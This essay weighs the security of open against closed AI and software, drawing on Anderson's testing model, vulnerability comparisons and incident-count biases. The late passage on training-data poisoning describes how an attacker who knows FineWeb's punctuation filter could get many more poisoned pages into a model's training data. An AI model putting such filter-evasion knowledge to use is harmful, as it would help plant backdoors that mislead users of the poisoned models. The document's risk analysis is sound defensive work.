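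Anderson expected this advantage to be small, because a large commercial product might have dozens of paid testers and tens of thousands of outside testers. If every tester ran the same number of tests, 50 paid testers would contribute only a tenth as much as 50,000 outside testers, even if each paid tester's test counted as much as 100 outside tests (λ = 100).

AI weakens that reasoning, since a company can now run huge numbers of tests without hiring anyone. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) describes MDASH, a Microsoft system of more than 100 specialised AI agents that analyse the company's proprietary code. It helped researchers find 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows's networking and login code, including four critical ones that let an attacker run code remotely.

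Open projects can receive the same kind of help. Google used language models to write tests for 272 open-source projects. The tests covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code and found 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, may have been there for two decades. But Google chose those projects, and a small library that no large company depends on may get no such help.

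AI may also reduce λ, the attackers' handicap from not having the code. Hugging Face points out that AI systems are getting better at working out what a compiled program does. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that the attacks Mythos Preview built from recently disclosed flaws worked on the closed Windows kernel as well as on Firefox, and that each cost roughly $2,000. This is evidence about exploiting flaws rather than finding them, since the flaws were already public. If λ falls to 1, closing the code gives no protection. λ may stay higher for a model available only through an API, because attackers see only its answers and have no program to take apart.

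Immediate repair is the least realistic of Anderson's assumptions, given the backlog of flaws found by AI that maintainers have not fixed. If nobody fixes the flaws that testing finds, testing does not help the defence, and secrecy has a clear advantage. Suppose a test with full access succeeds with probability 1/100, however much testing has already taken place. If λ = 10, an attacker then succeeds with probability 1/100 per test on the open system but only 1/1,000 on the closed one.

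Unwanted model behaviour is harder for outsiders to fix than ordinary software bugs when only the model's weights are released. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can fine-tune their own copies or add filters, but for a deeper repair they have to ask the original developer, much as they would with a proprietary product. Open weights alone therefore help defenders less than open source code does.

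Attackers also have an advantage against old copies. If someone downloads an open system after 1,000 tests and never updates it, while public testing continues to 10,000, testers will find about K × ln(10,000/1,000) more flaws under Anderson's formula, or 2.3 if K = 1. An attacker can read about these flaws instead of searching for them, and they all still work on the old copy. Anderson cites a related argument by Eric Rescorla that disclosing and fixing independent flaws may do more harm than good, because patched software becomes only slightly harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. A provider that runs a closed model on its own servers can avoid this problem by updating the model, but closed software on customers' computers has the same problem as open software.

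Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is only a 0.1% chance that the defender has already removed the one the attacker finds.

A very large number of flaws favours attackers whether the system is open or closed, but it also strengthens the case for secrecy. Removing 1,000 flaws out of a million barely reduces the risk, so defenders lose little if secrecy makes them ten times slower, while the attacker needs 10,000 hours instead of 1,000. Language models may resemble this example, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and blocking one harmful prompt leaves most of the others.

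Other departures from the ideal favour openness. One tester can quickly find several bugs in a program that seemed reliable to another, so Anderson recommends a large and varied group of testers. Pumfleet saw the same pattern with AI security products, each of which found different vulnerabilities in Cal.com's code. Pumfleet took the resulting uncertainty as a reason to close the code, but it is also a reason to let more people test it.

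Closed vendors may also have little incentive to repair flaws that only they know about. Anderson's team found that makers of security products often kept quiet about bugs and released patches only when publicity forced them to. One vendor used up a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with obscure cryptographic processors, and secrecy had delayed the discovery of their flaws. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as protection.

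### Comparisons of open and closed software

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared the vulnerabilities that were public by January 2009 in eight open and nine closed software packages, including browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. The median severity on a ten-point scale was 5.7 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones. Highly severe flaws typically made up 30% of the vulnerabilities in open packages and 46% in closed ones.

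Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). But with only 17 packages, the study could have missed a fairly large difference, so it does not show that the two groups were equally secure.

Four pairs of similar products show how misleading a simple count of flaws can be:

| Type | Closed product | Published flaws | Unpatched | Open product | Published flaws | Unpatched |
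|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 66% | Firefox 2 | 167 | 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 65% | Thunderbird 1 | 110 | 5% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 83 | 48% | Apache 2 | 80 | 26% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003 | 99 | 4% | OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 21% |

Thunderbird had nearly five times as many published flaws as Outlook Express, despite being available for a shorter time. But only 6 of Thunderbird's flaws had no patch, compared with 15 of Outlook Express's. Across all the packages, the median unpatched share was 17.6% for open software and 30.4% for closed. This share varied far more among the closed products, and Microsoft made both the best and the worst of them. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

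Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of flaws, and his results were less favourable to open source. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that he used 400 million alerts, collected over two years from intrusion-detection systems at 960 clients of a security company. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed software, and the attempts eventually reached about 50% more of their potential targets.

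On the Dailydave security mailing list, dave (2010) objected that one widely exploited bug in WordPress, the open-source publishing software, could have skewed the study's result. The study also covered only publicly known vulnerabilities, so it would not include attacks that secretly exploited unknown flaws in closed products.

These studies are most relevant to the ordinary software around models, such as training libraries and servers, though they are more than 15 years old and predate AI systems that search for flaws. They are much less relevant to weights and training data. A backdoor normally has no CVE, so it would not appear in Schryen's data, and a system that watches for known attacks on a network would not recognise a poisoned web page. Robustness tests compare models directly, but safety training and filters explain more of their results than openness does.

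To compare poisoning rates, researchers would have to search the training data of open and closed developers equally thoroughly, count the successful attacks and divide by the number of projects in each group. In the large poisoning studies described earlier, researchers searched public data or planted the poison themselves, so the studies do not include a rate for closed developers to compare with one for open developers.

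### Why incident counts mislead

Open development can look more dangerous than closed development if a larger share of the attacks on it become public. For example, if open and closed developers each suffer 20 attacks in a year, and outsiders learn of 80% of the attacks on open projects and 10% of those on closed ones, the public record will contain 16 open incidents and 2 closed ones. Open development will then look eight times as dangerous.

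Better detection can increase the number of reported vulnerabilities even if software has not become less secure. Vulnerabilities submitted to the CVE system rose by 263% from 2020 to 2025. In an interview with Open Source Security (2025), a researcher said that vulnerability reports in open-source software had grown by 98% a year since 2017, while the open-source world had grown by about 25%. The researcher suggested that more people might be looking for vulnerabilities.

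Closed vendors report many flaws too. Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026 fixed about 964, including 104 critical ones. Customers install the affected products, so Microsoft has to tell them about the update. A company that repairs a model on its own servers can often do so without telling anyone. In a LinuxInsider interview, analyst Jay Lyman asked how many vulnerabilities people had found in proprietary code without reporting them.

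Popularity also affects the number of reported vulnerabilities. In the early 2000s, Windows and Linux each had about fifty a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. More users mean more accidental testing, which should make a system more reliable, but they also make it a more valuable target. Anderson inferred that Linux had better code, more effective testing or both, but the equal counts could not show which. Similarly, a comparison between a famous open model and a little-known closed one could not separate the effect of openness from that of popularity.

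Many incidents also can't be classified as purely open or closed. Nearly all modern software contains open-source components, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, a closed model, partly on the public Common Crawl archive. If attackers had broken into OpenAI through Ray, the incident would have counted as an open-source failure when classified by vulnerable component, but a closed-source one when classified by affected company. R Street lists ShadowRay among the risks of open-source AI, but it was equally a risk for companies that kept their models secret.

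### What openness adds to the risk

The marginal-risk test avoids some of these problems by counting only the danger that openness adds to what closed systems and existing public tools already create. A serious risk has a small marginal component if it would be almost as large without the open release. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered new restrictions on open-weight models and found too little evidence to justify broad limits.

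A developer who trains a model on Common Crawl can publish the code that filters the web pages or keep it secret. The crawler will collect the same pages either way, so an attacker who controls a website can still try to get poisoned pages into the training data. The marginal risk of publishing the code is the number of additional poisoned pages that get through because the attacker can read the filter.

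Publishing FineWeb's rule about punctuation at the end of paragraphs could help an attacker get more poisoned pages past it. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for one tool's pages, an attacker who knew the rule would get 919 of 1,000 crawled pages through, compared with 164 for an attacker who didn't. This increase of 755 pages is close to the worst case, because an attacker who writes ordinary prose would use full stops anyway.

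If the developer uses FineWeb's filters unchanged, the attacker can already read them and would get 919 pages through even if the developer published nothing. Publishing then adds almost no risk, though it would add more for a developer with an unusual private filter.

Publishing a data filter can also help the defence. Outsiders who read the filter may notice that it accepts nonsense with correct punctuation, as Zhang and colleagues did with FineWeb, and the developer can improve it before the next training run. If nobody examines the filter, or the developer ignores reported flaws, publication adds risk without this benefit.

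The answer depends on the starting point, and comparing each release only with the situation just before it can hide a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks minor, but together they make the risk about 2.6 times as large. Anyone applying the test to a series of releases should therefore also compare the latest one with the situation before the first.
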